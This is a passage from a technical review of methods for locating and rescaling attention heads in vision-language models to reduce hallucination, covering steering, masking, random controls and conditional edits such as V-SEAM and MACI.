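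Weaker steering might separate the lists because of how the softmax works. With δ = 10,000, every steered head puts all its attention on the chosen photograph and none on the text, regardless of where it normally attends. With δ = 3, the head's normal attention pattern still affects the result. Very strong steering may therefore erase the differences in attention by which the heads were chosen. It also seems to bring little benefit, because Gandikota and Bau reached 79.8 percent with δ = 10, almost as much as with 10,000.

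### Masking separates the lists

Steering shows whether a set of heads can change the answer, but the model may not normally rely on those heads. Kadir and Sonntag's second test therefore stopped the heads from seeing the image, by subtracting 10,000 from their attention scores for all image tokens. The heads could still read the text. The model answered 400 multiple-choice questions about what a photograph showed, once with the right photograph and once with an unrelated one:

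necessity score = drop in P(correct) with the right photograph − drop with the unrelated one

| Heads that can't see the image | Necessity score |
|---|---|
| Descriptions, question tokens, photographs | 0.126 |
| Descriptions, question tokens, comics | 0.116 |
| Positions, question tokens, comics | 0.043 |
| Positions, question tokens, photographs | 0.036 |
| The four lists read from the last token | −0.009 to 0.002 |
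| 100 heads with the most attention to the image | −0.002 |

For each of the first two lists, Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched random sets. The random sets averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007, and both chosen lists beat all of them. The last row shows that the heads that attend most to the image are not the ones the model depends on, which agrees with Kim and colleagues.

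The subtraction in the formula was meant to remove general damage, such as a disturbance that would lower accuracy on any question. It can't do this well because the model was already close to guessing when given an unrelated photograph, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Kadir and Sonntag therefore added sets of heads chosen to cause damage: heads that mostly attend to the first token, heads that mostly attend to text, all heads in three neighbouring layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None had a necessity score above 0.025. To confirm that these sets could do harm, they also stopped the heads from attending to the text on questions that text alone could answer. The probability of the right answer fell by 0.23 to 0.78 for every set except the first-token heads, so the low necessity scores don't necessarily mean that these heads are unimportant.

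Even so, the model can usually answer correctly without the chosen heads. Blocking the heads on the best list from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer only from 0.995 to 0.883. The effects were larger in a harder test using grids of four photographs, where Kadir and Sonntag compared hiding the relevant photograph from the heads with hiding another one. For the lists read from the question or the answer, the effect was 25 to 53 percent as large as that of greying out the photograph. For those read from the last token, it was at most 1 percent as large.

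They also found that image information enters at the question and answer options. Blocking the best list's heads from attending to the image at those tokens alone gave a necessity score of 0.140, as large as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last token gave zero. By the time the model reaches the last token, the question tokens already hold the image information it needs. This fits the patching results of Wang and colleagues, in which the question text dominates the later layers.

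The question format may explain part of this. Salazar and colleagues found that object naming relies more on the question tokens when the prompt lists the possible answers, as it does here. Heads that attend to the image from the last token could matter more when the model has to describe something freely, as in Gandikota and Bau's work.

### When the answer is a set of coordinates

The most useful position was different when models had to draw a box around a described object by writing its coordinates. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) ranked heads on this task by their attention to the correct region, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B still placed the box correctly. With all heads intact, it did so in 91.3 percent of cases.

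| Heads masked | Ranked from answer tokens | Ranked from prompt tokens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.1% | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 33.4% | 80.5% | 91.1% |
| 20 | 20.4% | 51.1% | 91.1% |
| 50 | 9.3% | 7.2% | 90.0% |

Park and colleagues conclude that answer tokens are the best source. This is clearly right for this model with 10 or 20 heads, but prompt tokens do slightly better with 5 or 50. A study that tested only 5 or only 50 heads could have reached the opposite conclusion.

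On Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice questions, attention from the question's tokens was better for finding important heads than attention from the answer's. For descriptions and photographs, the list of heads chosen from the answer's tokens had a necessity score of only 0.010, compared with 0.126 for the list chosen from the question's. This is plausibly because the tasks differ. A model that writes coordinates has to locate the object while it writes, whereas a model that answers with one letter can extract what it needs from the image before it answers. The two groups also masked different things, since setting a head's output to zero removes the information it takes from the text as well as from the image.

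The heads found with boxes also mattered for other questions. When Park and colleagues masked 20 of them, scores fell from 74.8 to 51.0 percent on questions about attributes and from 87.6 to 68.7 percent on CV-Bench, a benchmark that includes questions about spatial relations. Masking random heads lowered either score by about half a point. Park and colleagues see this as evidence of a general mechanism for finding what the text refers to, but masking heads that matter for almost any task would produce the same pattern. A related model with these heads masked still wrote well-formed boxes but put them in the wrong place, so the heads aren't needed for writing itself. This evidence helps, but masking other heads known to be important would be a better test.

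Wang and colleagues found few positive heads shared between V-SEAM's concept levels, whereas here one set of 20 heads affected both the attribute questions and a benchmark that partly covers relations. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but finding an object may require shared heads and judging its colour or position more specialised ones.

Sun and colleagues ranked heads using the question's tokens, then masked the top-ranked ones in Qwen3-VL-4B and tested the model on long documents with images. Masking the top five lowered its score from about 45.3 to 27.0, and masking the top 30 brought it below 7. For comparison, they also masked random heads and the lowest-ranked heads, and the lowest-ranked did less harm than the random ones. The lowest-ranked heads are therefore too easy a comparison, because even heads picked at random would seem important next to them.

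### Rules for random controls, and V-SEAM's single row

Kadir and Sonntag recommend many random sets matched by layer and by attention to the image, a check for general damage, and a range of set sizes. How many random sets a researcher needs follows from the way they compute significance. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the chosen heads, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With 20 random sets, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. That is barely low enough for one list and not low enough for 12, because testing more lists makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance. With 250 sets the minimum is 0.004, which is still just below 0.05 after multiplying by 12. Kadir and Sonntag used 250 sets for only two lists. Their tests on other datasets and models used a single random set each, so the results of those tests are weaker.

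V-SEAM's accuracy table has one row for random heads, called "random remove". Removing ten random heads changed LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.72 to 84.57 percent, while removing the ten positive heads lowered it to 82.34 and removing the ten negative heads raised it to 88.51. The random set has the right size, but otherwise the row meets little of the advice:

- **Many matched sets.** The row gives one figure for each concept level and no range. Its description says only that ten heads were dropped at random, with no mention of layers. This matters because LLaVA's positive heads are concentrated in layers 10 to 16. Wang and colleagues report significance tests on 1,000 resamples, but they resampled the questions. Such tests can't show how ten other random heads would have done.
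- **General damage.** Random heads are a weak check for this, because most heads matter little. The loss of about 2.4 points from removing the positive heads could partly be damage that any ten important heads would cause. The gain from removing the negative heads is harder to explain in this way, since damage doesn't normally improve accuracy.
- **Set size.** The row covers only sets of ten. Wang and colleagues did vary the share of the data used to choose the heads, which tests whether the choice is stable but not whether ten is a good number.

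Meeting the first of these standards would take roughly half as many runs as the original search for the heads. V-SEAM has 14 lists per model, a positive and a negative one for each of seven tasks. Each list would need at least 279 random sets for all 14 to pass at the 5 percent level after the same correction. Running every set on the questions of its own task would take about 7 million runs per model.

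## Rescaling the chosen heads

V-SEAM uses masking to identify positive and negative heads for each task. While the model answers, V-SEAM strengthens the positive heads and weakens the negative ones by amounts that depend on their masking scores.

### V-SEAM's rule

Wang and colleagues take the size c of each head's score, ignoring its sign, and convert it into a number λ between 0 and 1:

λ = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

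Here c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest values on the same list. They then multiply the output of each positive head by 1 + λ and that of each negative head by 1 − λ. Suppose each list had only three heads, with scores of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02:

| Score | λ | Factor for a positive head | Factor for a negative head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

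The rule always doubles the strongest positive head, switches off the strongest negative head and leaves the weakest head on each list unchanged. It therefore changes at most nine heads in a list of ten.

The factors depend only on how the scores compare within a list. Scores of 0.0006, 0.0004 and 0.0002 would produce the same factors as those in the table, so V-SEAM edits a list of nearly irrelevant heads as strongly as a list of influential ones. A single outlier also changes the other factors. If the top score were 0.20 instead of 0.06, the factor for the middle positive head would fall from 1.5 to 1.11.

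The formula treats the two lists as separate, so it doesn't specify how to rescale a head that appears on both. InstructBLIP has four such heads for colour. If one had a λ of 0.5 on each list, it would need to be scaled by both 1.5 and 0.5. Applying both factors would multiply its output by 0.75, while keeping only the latest factor would make the result depend on the order of the lists.

In LLaVA, heads such as L0.H11 move from one list to another only when the task changes, so anyone using the lists must know the type of question before choosing the scaling factors.

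### Where the factor enters the model

The edit adds one line to the model's normal computation, marked here with an arrow:

```
for each layer l:
    x = normalise(r)                      # r is the residual stream
    for each head h:
        z[h] = attention_head(l, h, x)    # output at every position
        z[h] = factor[l][h] * z[h]        # <-- 1 for unlisted heads
    r = r + output_projection(l, z)
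    r = r + mlp(l, normalise(r))
```

Each chosen head's output has to be multiplied by its factor before the output projection, which adds the heads' contributions together. Because the projection is linear, a researcher could get the same result by multiplying the head's block of the projection matrix by the factor once and saving the edited model. Keeping the factors separate makes it easier to switch between lists of heads.

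### Choosing heads for each image, or by depth

Other researchers rescale heads without scoring them against right answers. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, select heads whose output changes most when the image is removed. Their method, Vision-aware Head Reinforcement, was designed to make the model rely less on habits of language, such as mentioning a cup whenever there is a table. It works through the chosen layers in order:

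1. As the model prepares its first word, compute each head's output with the image and without it. The head's score is the Euclidean distance between the two.
2. Set the score to zero if both the distance and the size of the output without the image are more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. Such a head becomes unusually active when the image disappears, so strengthening it wouldn't help the image.
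3. Double the outputs of the half of the layer's heads with the highest scores, then move to the next layer.
4. Keep the same heads for the rest of the answer.

In LLaVA-1.5, He and colleagues doubled about 240 of the 1,024 heads, all in the second layer and the last 14 layers. They tested the change on detailed image descriptions, using CHAIR to count objects that a description mentions but the picture doesn't contain, and on POPE's yes/no questions. POPE's F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that the model finds.

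| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 45.3 → 37.8% | 85.4 → 85.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.7 → 33.3% | 85.0 → 85.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.1 → 25.0% | 88.5 → 88.9 |

The improvement is substantial for descriptions but tiny for yes/no questions. He et al. suggest that language habits have fewer chances to cause errors in short answers.

Choosing the heads separately for each image was important. When the heads selected for one example were doubled for every image, 44.7 percent of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 33.3 percent for the full method. For LLaVA-NeXT the figure was 37.0 percent, which is worse than with no editing. This test also controls for the number of heads doubled in each layer, which stayed roughly the same. It doesn't rule out fixed lists, since these heads came from a single example and V-SEAM's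 lists average over many questions.

Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, work with VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer. They strengthen two groups of heads, each by a fixed factor:

- Perception heads are in layers up to 7 and give at least 22 percent of their attention to the image. Their factor is 1.16.
- Reasoning heads are in layer 3 or later and give at most 1 percent of their attention to the image. Their factor is 1.30.

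Accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 points across three models and five benchmarks, with individual gains between 0.2 and 6.8 points. Lu and colleagues chose the layer limits after trying many settings on one of the models, Ocean-R1, with three of the benchmark categories they report. Ocean-R1 also had the largest average gain, 5.4 points, and part of it may come from this tuning. Their main experiments don't compare the chosen heads with random ones, which matters because Kim and colleagues and Kadir and Sonntag found that attention to the image is a poor guide to a head's importance.

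### How many heads, and how strongly

The three methods differ widely in how many heads they rescale and by how much. V-SEAM selects 20 heads per task and scales them by factors from 0 to 2. Vision-aware Head Reinforcement scales almost a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's heads by 2, while Lu and colleagues make small changes to a group of heads whose size varies from token to token.

He and colleagues give the clearest data on strength. They applied different factors to the same kind of heads in LLaVA-1.5:

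| Factor | Descriptions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that are invented | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 21.0% | 86 |
| 0.5 | 55.8% | 17.3% | 84 |
| 1 (no edit) | 49.7% | 14.3% | 83 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 9.7% | 81 |
| 3 | 27.0% | 8.7% | 88 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 145 |

The results form a smooth curve up to a factor of 3, and weakening the heads makes the descriptions worse. Together, these findings are good evidence that the heads affect how closely the text follows the image. He and colleagues conclude that a factor of 4 disrupts the model, even though it gives the best CHAIR score. CHAIR counts only wrong objects, so a long text that names hardly any objects would score very well. Choosing a factor therefore requires a second measure that gets worse when the model stops describing the picture, such as the number of real objects mentioned. He and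 colleagues chose a factor of 2 to limit disturbance to the model's internal states.

Rescaling more heads doesn't necessarily improve results. Lu and colleagues got their best results when they selected about 50 to 150 reasoning heads, or roughly 6 percent of all heads, and accuracy gradually fell as the share rose to 18 percent. He and colleagues found that going beyond the last 14 layers made the text worse without further reducing invented objects. In V-SEAM, changing the number of heads can also change the strength of the rescaling, because adding an eleventh head with a lower score would change c_min and therefore the factors of most of the others.

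The best number also depends on the task. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the vision heads with the largest contributions from a VLM and had another model judge the output:

| Heads removed | Captions judged accurate | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Removing ten heads made captions worse but improved question answering by four points, a gain small enough that it could be noise. Removing 20 heads lowered caption scores by 17 points but still made answers no worse. A list of heads tuned on captions could therefore be a poor choice for answering questions.

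### Which positions, and whether to remove heads entirely

V-SEAM multiplies a head's output at every token position. Wang and colleagues also masked every position when they scored the heads. Restricting the edit to the last position would disturb the model less, but it might come too late. Kadir and Sonntag found that image information reaches the answer mainly through the question and the answer options, not the last token.

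When the model generates a longer answer, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and doesn't recompute them for each new word. If the chosen heads changed from word to word, the stored vectors would come from differently edited versions of the model. He and colleagues avoid this by selecting heads only once, at the first word.

Simply removing the negative heads achieves most of what V-SEAM's graded factors do:

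| Average accuracy | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.72% | 87.04% |
| Ten negative heads removed | 88.51% | 90.85% |
| Both lists rescaled | 89.48% | 91.65% |

Removing negative heads accounts for about four fifths of the gain in both models. The remaining point or so could come from strengthening positive heads, weakening some negative heads instead of removing them, or both. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, so we can't separate their effects. Removal is simpler because it needs only a ranking of the heads. Graded factors make more sense for a head with mixed effects, since a factor of 0.5 keeps half of the head's contribution to right answers.

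### Scaling an output does not redirect attention

Rescaling a head changes how much its output counts but not where it looks. Suppose a head gives 10 percent of its attention to a dog, whose tokens have the value vector a, and 90 percent to the grass, with the value vector b. Four treatments give different outputs:

| Change | Head output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10a + 0.90b |
| Double the head's output | 0.20a + 1.80b |
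| Double the dog's value vectors | 0.20a + 0.90b |
| Add log 2 to the dog's attention scores | 0.18a + 0.82b |

Doubling the output doubles the contributions of both the dog and the grass, so their ratio stays at 1 to 9. The last two changes both raise the ratio to 2 to 9. Value scaling makes the output larger and leaves the attention weights unchanged, while the bias takes attention away from the grass.

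Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Reason*, compared value scaling with two ways of changing attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the model to write down a box around the relevant part of the image before answering, then altered the image tokens inside that box in every head and layer, whereas V-SEAM edits only selected heads. The first alternative to value scaling was the bias in the example. The second multiplied keys as well as values. Scaling keys has an uneven effect, because doubling a key raises an attention score of 3 to 6 but lowers a score of −3 to −6. This method was unstable at higher strengths, so they used a factor of only 1.01.

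| Treatment | V* | HR-Bench | COCO-ObjQA | Seconds per question | Change in attention to the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 72.4% | 66.0% | 86.9% | 1.92 | – |
| Attention bias, log 2 | 76.8% | 68.2% | 89.3% | 2.71 | +0.24 points |
| Values × 2 | 77.4% | 70.2% | 89.4% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Keys and values × 1.01 | 74.3% | 68.5% | 89.3% | 2.33 | +0.26 points |

The first two benchmarks test fine detail in large images, and COCO-ObjQA asks about single objects in everyday photographs. Value scaling was the most accurate on all three, but it beat the bias by only 0.1 to 2 points. It was also faster, because the bias requires the model to compute its attention scores explicitly and rules out some optimised routines. The zero in the last column refers only to the direct effect, since attention in later layers can still change when those layers receive a different residual stream.

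The gains over the unedited model may come partly from asking the model to find the relevant region first. A later experiment gives a better estimate of the effect of value scaling. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the model to choose useful regions, one with value scaling and one without. The version with scaling scored 4.1 points higher on V*, 3.0 on HR-Bench and 1.5 on COCO-ObjQA. Scaling factors above 2 reduced accuracy.

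Scaling changes the strength of a head's output, but not which tokens the head attends to. If a head puts 0.1 percent of its attention on a dog in the image, doubling its output adds almost nothing about the dog. Scaling can suppress a negative head that attends to the grass, but can't redirect it to the dog. Attention steering could do that, but it risks cutting the head off from other necessary tokens, including the text.

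### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

V-SEAM assumes that heads with a large effect on the answer are good ones to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, challenged a similar assumption about facts in language models. They used causal tracing to estimate which layers of GPT-J, a text-only model, carried each of 652 facts. They then edited the MLP weights of one layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one, and checked whether the edit worked better in layers with a stronger tracing effect.

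In tests by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent. In layer 6, the usual place for this edit, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits. The tracing results were hardly more useful for erasing facts or reinforcing them. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing correctly shows where the information is, but not the best place to change it.

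The objection seems stronger for some models than for others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

These studies edited layers, but Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a text-only model, and added a fixed vector to each head's output to make the answers more truthful. This worked much better than the same kind of edit in 16 random sets of heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. They also edited 24 heads one at a time and found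 that five were each enough on their own. None of the five had scored highly with the probes.

A trained edit is much more flexible than V-SEAM's single factor per head, so random heads might not work as well under V-SEAM's rule. But the experiment still weakens the inference that the model processes colour in the colour heads because rescaling them improves answers about colour. The improvement shows only that the edit works. A stronger test would be to learn the best factors for many layer-matched random sets of heads and check whether V-SEAM's heads still performed better.

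V-SEAM largely avoids the objection for negative heads, because scoring and editing them are nearly the same operation. Masking a head shows what happens when its contribution disappears, at least when the other heads remain unchanged. The inference is much weaker for positive heads, because Wang and colleagues score them by removing them but edit them by strengthening them.

### Why doubling is not the reverse of removing

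A masking score compares the model with a head (a factor of 1) and without it (roughly a factor of 0), so it doesn't measure the effect of doubling the head's output. For example, the probability of the right answer could be 60 percent without the head, 80 percent with it and 70 percent with its output doubled. The later layers learned to work with the head at its normal strength, so strengthening or weakening it can disturb them. This is especially likely if part of the head's output is a constant that later layers rely on, like the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B.

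He and colleagues prove that strengthening a head turns the normalised residual stream towards the vector the head adds. In the earlier example, where a head adds (2, 0) to a stream of (0, 4), doubling its output reduces the angle between the sum and the head's vector from 63 to 45 degrees. But the proof applies to any single head, including one that points to the wrong answer, so it doesn't show the new direction is better. It also doesn't guarantee the same result for each head when several change together.

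Another problem is that V-SEAM scores positive heads only on questions the model already answers correctly, where strengthening a head can increase confidence but not accuracy. Any gain in accuracy must come from questions the model gets wrong, which these scores don't cover. A head that supports whichever answer is already most likely can therefore rank as positive, even though doubling its output would make wrong answers harder to correct.

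Effects measured separately may not add up either. On MathVision, a set of mathematical questions with images, Lu and colleagues tested each group of heads alone and then both together in R1-Onevision:

| Heads strengthened | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Perception heads | 33.9% |
| Reasoning heads | 29.6% |
| Both groups | 39.1% |

Adding the separate effects would predict about 30 percent. V-SEAM scores its heads one at a time and then changes up to 18 of them together, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge not knowing whether the heads reinforce or counteract each other. Strengthening only the positive heads, on questions not used to score them, would show whether that half of the rule helps. If a head helps on some questions and hurts on others, any fixed factor is a compromise, and it may be better to edit the head only for certain inputs.

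## Suppressing heads only when the text contradicts the image

A fixed edit, such as V-SEAM's rescaling, changes how the model processes every question, including those it already answers correctly. *V-ITI* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting damage over-intervention. Its edit strengthens the image's share of a head's output, but only when a small classifier classifies the head as neglecting the image. With LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8 to 87.0 percent with the classifier and to 84.3 percent without it. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 51.7 percent with the classifier and fell to 49.8 percent without it. The version without the classifier also edited every head in the selected layers instead of only the most suitable ones, so the timing of the edit may account for only part of the difference.

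An edit that always favours the image also fails when the model should follow the text. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry was in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. By patching heads between the two runs, they found that 2.5 to 4.8 percent of heads strongly influenced which answer the model gave. They then set to zero the main heads supporting the switch from the pictured colour to the usual one, using only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. The answer about strawberries in general changed from red to blue in 68 to 96 percent of cases, while the answer about the picture changed in at most 7.5 percent, so testing the edit only on visual questions would reveal little of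 the damage.

### Questions with a false premise

A question such as "How many fins does the fish have?" has a false premise if the picture shows a hummingbird. A good answer points out that there is no fish. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMMC, a dataset of 20,000 such questions. GPT-4o-mini edited real questions about photographs, replacing an object, an attribute or a relation with one that didn't match the picture, and people checked the results. Every model tested accepted the false premise in more than 40 percent of cases. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the figure was 84 or 93 percent, depending on which language model judged the answers.

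These items are useful for studying conditional edits because each misleading question is paired with an ordinary question about the same picture. The edit should change the answer to the misleading question but not the answer to the ordinary one.

### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used these pairs to score every head in five models. Unlike in V-SEAM's patching experiments, the image stays the same and the question changes. The procedure starts with a measure of how strongly the model favours the false premise:

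A = log p(hallucinated answer) − log p(factual answer)

Both answers are single tokens that name an object. For each head, they copied its output from the run with the ordinary question into the run with the misleading one, and averaged the change:

score = average of (A_misleading − A_patched)

If A is 1.2 for the misleading question and falls to 0.9 after the copy, the head scores 0.3. A positive score marks a driving head, which pushes the model towards the false premise, and a negative score marks a resisting head. The average covers 256 training items, none of which appear in the validation or test data. Scoring the heads separately on each half of these items gave top-30 lists of driving heads that overlapped by 80 percent on average, and lists of resisting heads that overlapped by 65 percent.

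Jiang and colleagues call this path patching. The term usually refers to a narrower operation, in which the copied output affects the model only through one chosen path, such as directly from a head to the final logits, while the other heads keep their original outputs. The formula above does not specify a path, so as written it describes ordinary activation patching of single heads.

In all five models, the driving scores had a larger total than the resisting scores, on average 1.5 times as large. The resisting effect was concentrated in fewer heads. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27 percent of it, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14 percent of the driving effect. To test whether the scores predict behaviour, Jiang and colleagues set the outputs of heads to zero while the models answered 500 new questions. Removing driving heads made the models accept the false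 premise less often, and removing resisting heads made them accept it more often. Removing random sets of the same size changed little, though these sets were not matched by layer. The researchers used zero because replacing outputs with a mean made the generated text unstable.

The driving heads were found using only false premises about objects, but removing these heads also reduced hallucinations when the false premises were about attributes and relations. The table shows the drop in hallucination rate in percentage points.

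| Model | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.3 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.6 | 11.3 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 22.0 | 32.4 | 19.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.2 | 25.8 | 18.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | 20.2 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

V-SEAM's positive heads, by contrast, were mostly specific to one concept level. The most likely reason is that the driving heads carry over the question's assumptions rather than process objects as such. The scoring method would favour such heads. The ordinary question names the object actually in the picture, so a head that copies nouns from the question would carry the wrong noun in one run and the right one in the other, and would score as a driving head. Copying is useful when the question's assumptions are correct, which is a good reason not to remove these heads permanently.

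### MACI: a detector and a switch

MACI, the method that Jiang and colleagues built on these findings, removes the driving heads only when it detects a conflict:

1. While the model reads the prompt, average the outputs of the 40 strongest resisting heads at the last token.
2. Feed this vector to a logistic regression trained on misleading and ordinary questions, which returns an estimated probability of conflict.
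3. If the probability reaches a threshold, set the driving heads to zero. There are 30 to 64 of them, depending on the model.
4. Otherwise, leave the model unchanged.

Although the driving heads would have worked almost as well for detection, Jiang and colleagues used the resisting heads so that the edit wouldn't alter the signal that triggers it.

| Model | Hallucination, no edit | Driving heads always off | MACI | Accuracy on ordinary questions, no edit → MACI |
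|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2 → 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7 → 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9 → 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5 → 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4 → 56.9% |

For LLaVA-NeXT, this is an 18-point reduction, with a 1.9-point loss on ordinary questions. LLaVA-7B has a similar reduction but loses 6.5 points on ordinary questions, and it still answers as if two thirds of the false premises were true. In all five models, MACI reduced hallucination more than each of the four existing methods compared. Three of these methods change how the model selects output words, and the fourth also steers attention.

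The loss of accuracy on ordinary questions is less certain than the benefits. LLaVA-7B lost more than LLaVA-NeXT when DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers, but when Llama-3.3-70B judged them, LLaVA-7B lost only 1.5 points and LLaVA-NeXT lost 3.0. Jiang and colleagues also do not report accuracy on ordinary questions with the driving heads always off, so how much accuracy the detector preserves is unknown.

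The hallucination rate counts only answers that follow the false premise, so evasive or irrelevant answers lower it as much as correct ones do. A judge's average rating of answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell slightly in four models and stayed at 2.94 in Qwen3-VL.

### Three to ten heads, without a detector

A detector may be unnecessary if the edit is small enough. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that overstate how many objects a picture contains. The experiments used only pictures whose objects the model counted correctly when asked directly. The prompts overstated the number by one to five, for example "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more, they repeated the prompt's number in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases, and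 they described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were less confident of their count for these larger groups, which may be why they followed the prompt.

To find the responsible heads, the researchers replaced each head's output at every position with that head's average output across the prompt. This removes the differences between tokens but keeps some information about the prompt as a whole. They ranked heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompted number to the true one, then masked the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models.

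| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false number | 42.6 → 1.4% | 56.5 → 3.2% | 64.1 → 10.2% |
| Same, random heads from the same layers | 42.6 → 37.8% | 56.5 → 54.6% | 64.1 → 58.3% |
| Gives the true number | 45.7 → 77.8% | 37.7 → 70.7% | 30.5 → 70.9% |
| Counts correctly when asked directly | 76.9 → 81.2% | 78.5 → 79.3% | 80.3 → 79.4% |

The third row shows that most of the changed answers became correct, which MACI's hallucination rate does not show. Masking the same heads also helped when the prompt named a wrong colour, although colour was not used to choose them. The share of answers that accepted the wrong colour fell from 99 to 5 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 percent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 percent in Janus-Pro.

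The side effects were small. POPE accuracy stayed the same or rose by a point, and scores on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, changed by less than two points. On a task that required copying a sentence from the prompt, Qwen2-VL fell from 100 to 96 percent, and the other two models' scores didn't change.

This is the best evidence here against the need for a detector, but masking too many heads can undo the benefit. Masking ten heads in Qwen2-VL instead of three lowered the share of corrected answers from 67 to 3 percent, apparently because the larger edit disrupted the model's ability to generate text. MACI removes at least 30 heads, and nobody has compared it with a much smaller permanent edit on the same questions.

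Many of the heads in the counting study are in layer 0, whereas Jiang and colleagues found driving heads mainly in the middle and later layers. A head in layer 0 can alter how the number in the prompt enters every later layer, while a later head may affect only how the model uses that number.

### Suppressing only the text in a head's output

MACI and the counting study remove everything a head contributes, including what it takes from the image. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, keep the image part. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it splits exactly into a sum over the image tokens and a sum over the text tokens:

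z = z_image + z_text

For each new token, the method estimates how much each part supports the model's current choice. The measure ℓ is the log probability of that token, or log p(yes) − log p(no) for yes/no questions. Removing each part of each head in turn would take thousands of runs. Cheng and colleagues instead compute the gradient G of ℓ with respect to the head's output, which takes one backward pass for all heads, and use the approximations

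effect of image ≈ G · z_image
effect of text ≈ G · z_text

The method edits a head only if its text and image effects on the token have opposite signs. Among these heads, it selects those in which the text has the largest share of the total effect. If the text supports the token and the image opposes it, the method multiplies the text part by a factor between 0 and 0.5. If the text opposes the token and the image supports it, the factor is between 0.5 and 1. The method does not change the image part in either case.

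Suppose G is (0.2, −0.1), the image part is (−1, 1) and the text part is (3, 0). The image effect is −0.3 and the text effect is 0.6, so the head supports the token by 0.3. Multiplying only the text part by 0.25 changes the total to −0.3 + 0.15 = −0.15, so the head now opposes the token. Multiplying the whole head by 0.25 would give 0.075, because rescaling a whole head by a positive factor can't change the sign of its effect.

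In LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.8 to 34.2 percent. The descriptions still mentioned about 77 percent of real objects and became slightly longer, so the model didn't improve by saying less. POPE accuracy rose by 5.5 to 7.0 points across the three parts of the test. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because the reported 88.4 percent on the part with common objects is also the best result of a search over layer ranges on that same part.

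The two rules for conflicting heads seem to correct mostly the same errors. Average POPE accuracy was 81.4 percent without an edit, 87.3 percent when the method weakened only text that opposed the current answer, 87.5 percent when it weakened only text that supported it, and 87.7 percent with both. If each rule corrected a separate kind of error, using both should raise accuracy far more than using either alone.

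Wang and colleagues found that the question's tokens also carry information from the image, as did Kadir and Sonntag. Weakening a head's text part in a late layer can therefore discard visual evidence. This may be why the method worked best in layers 8 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5 and less well in late layers.

### Other triggers

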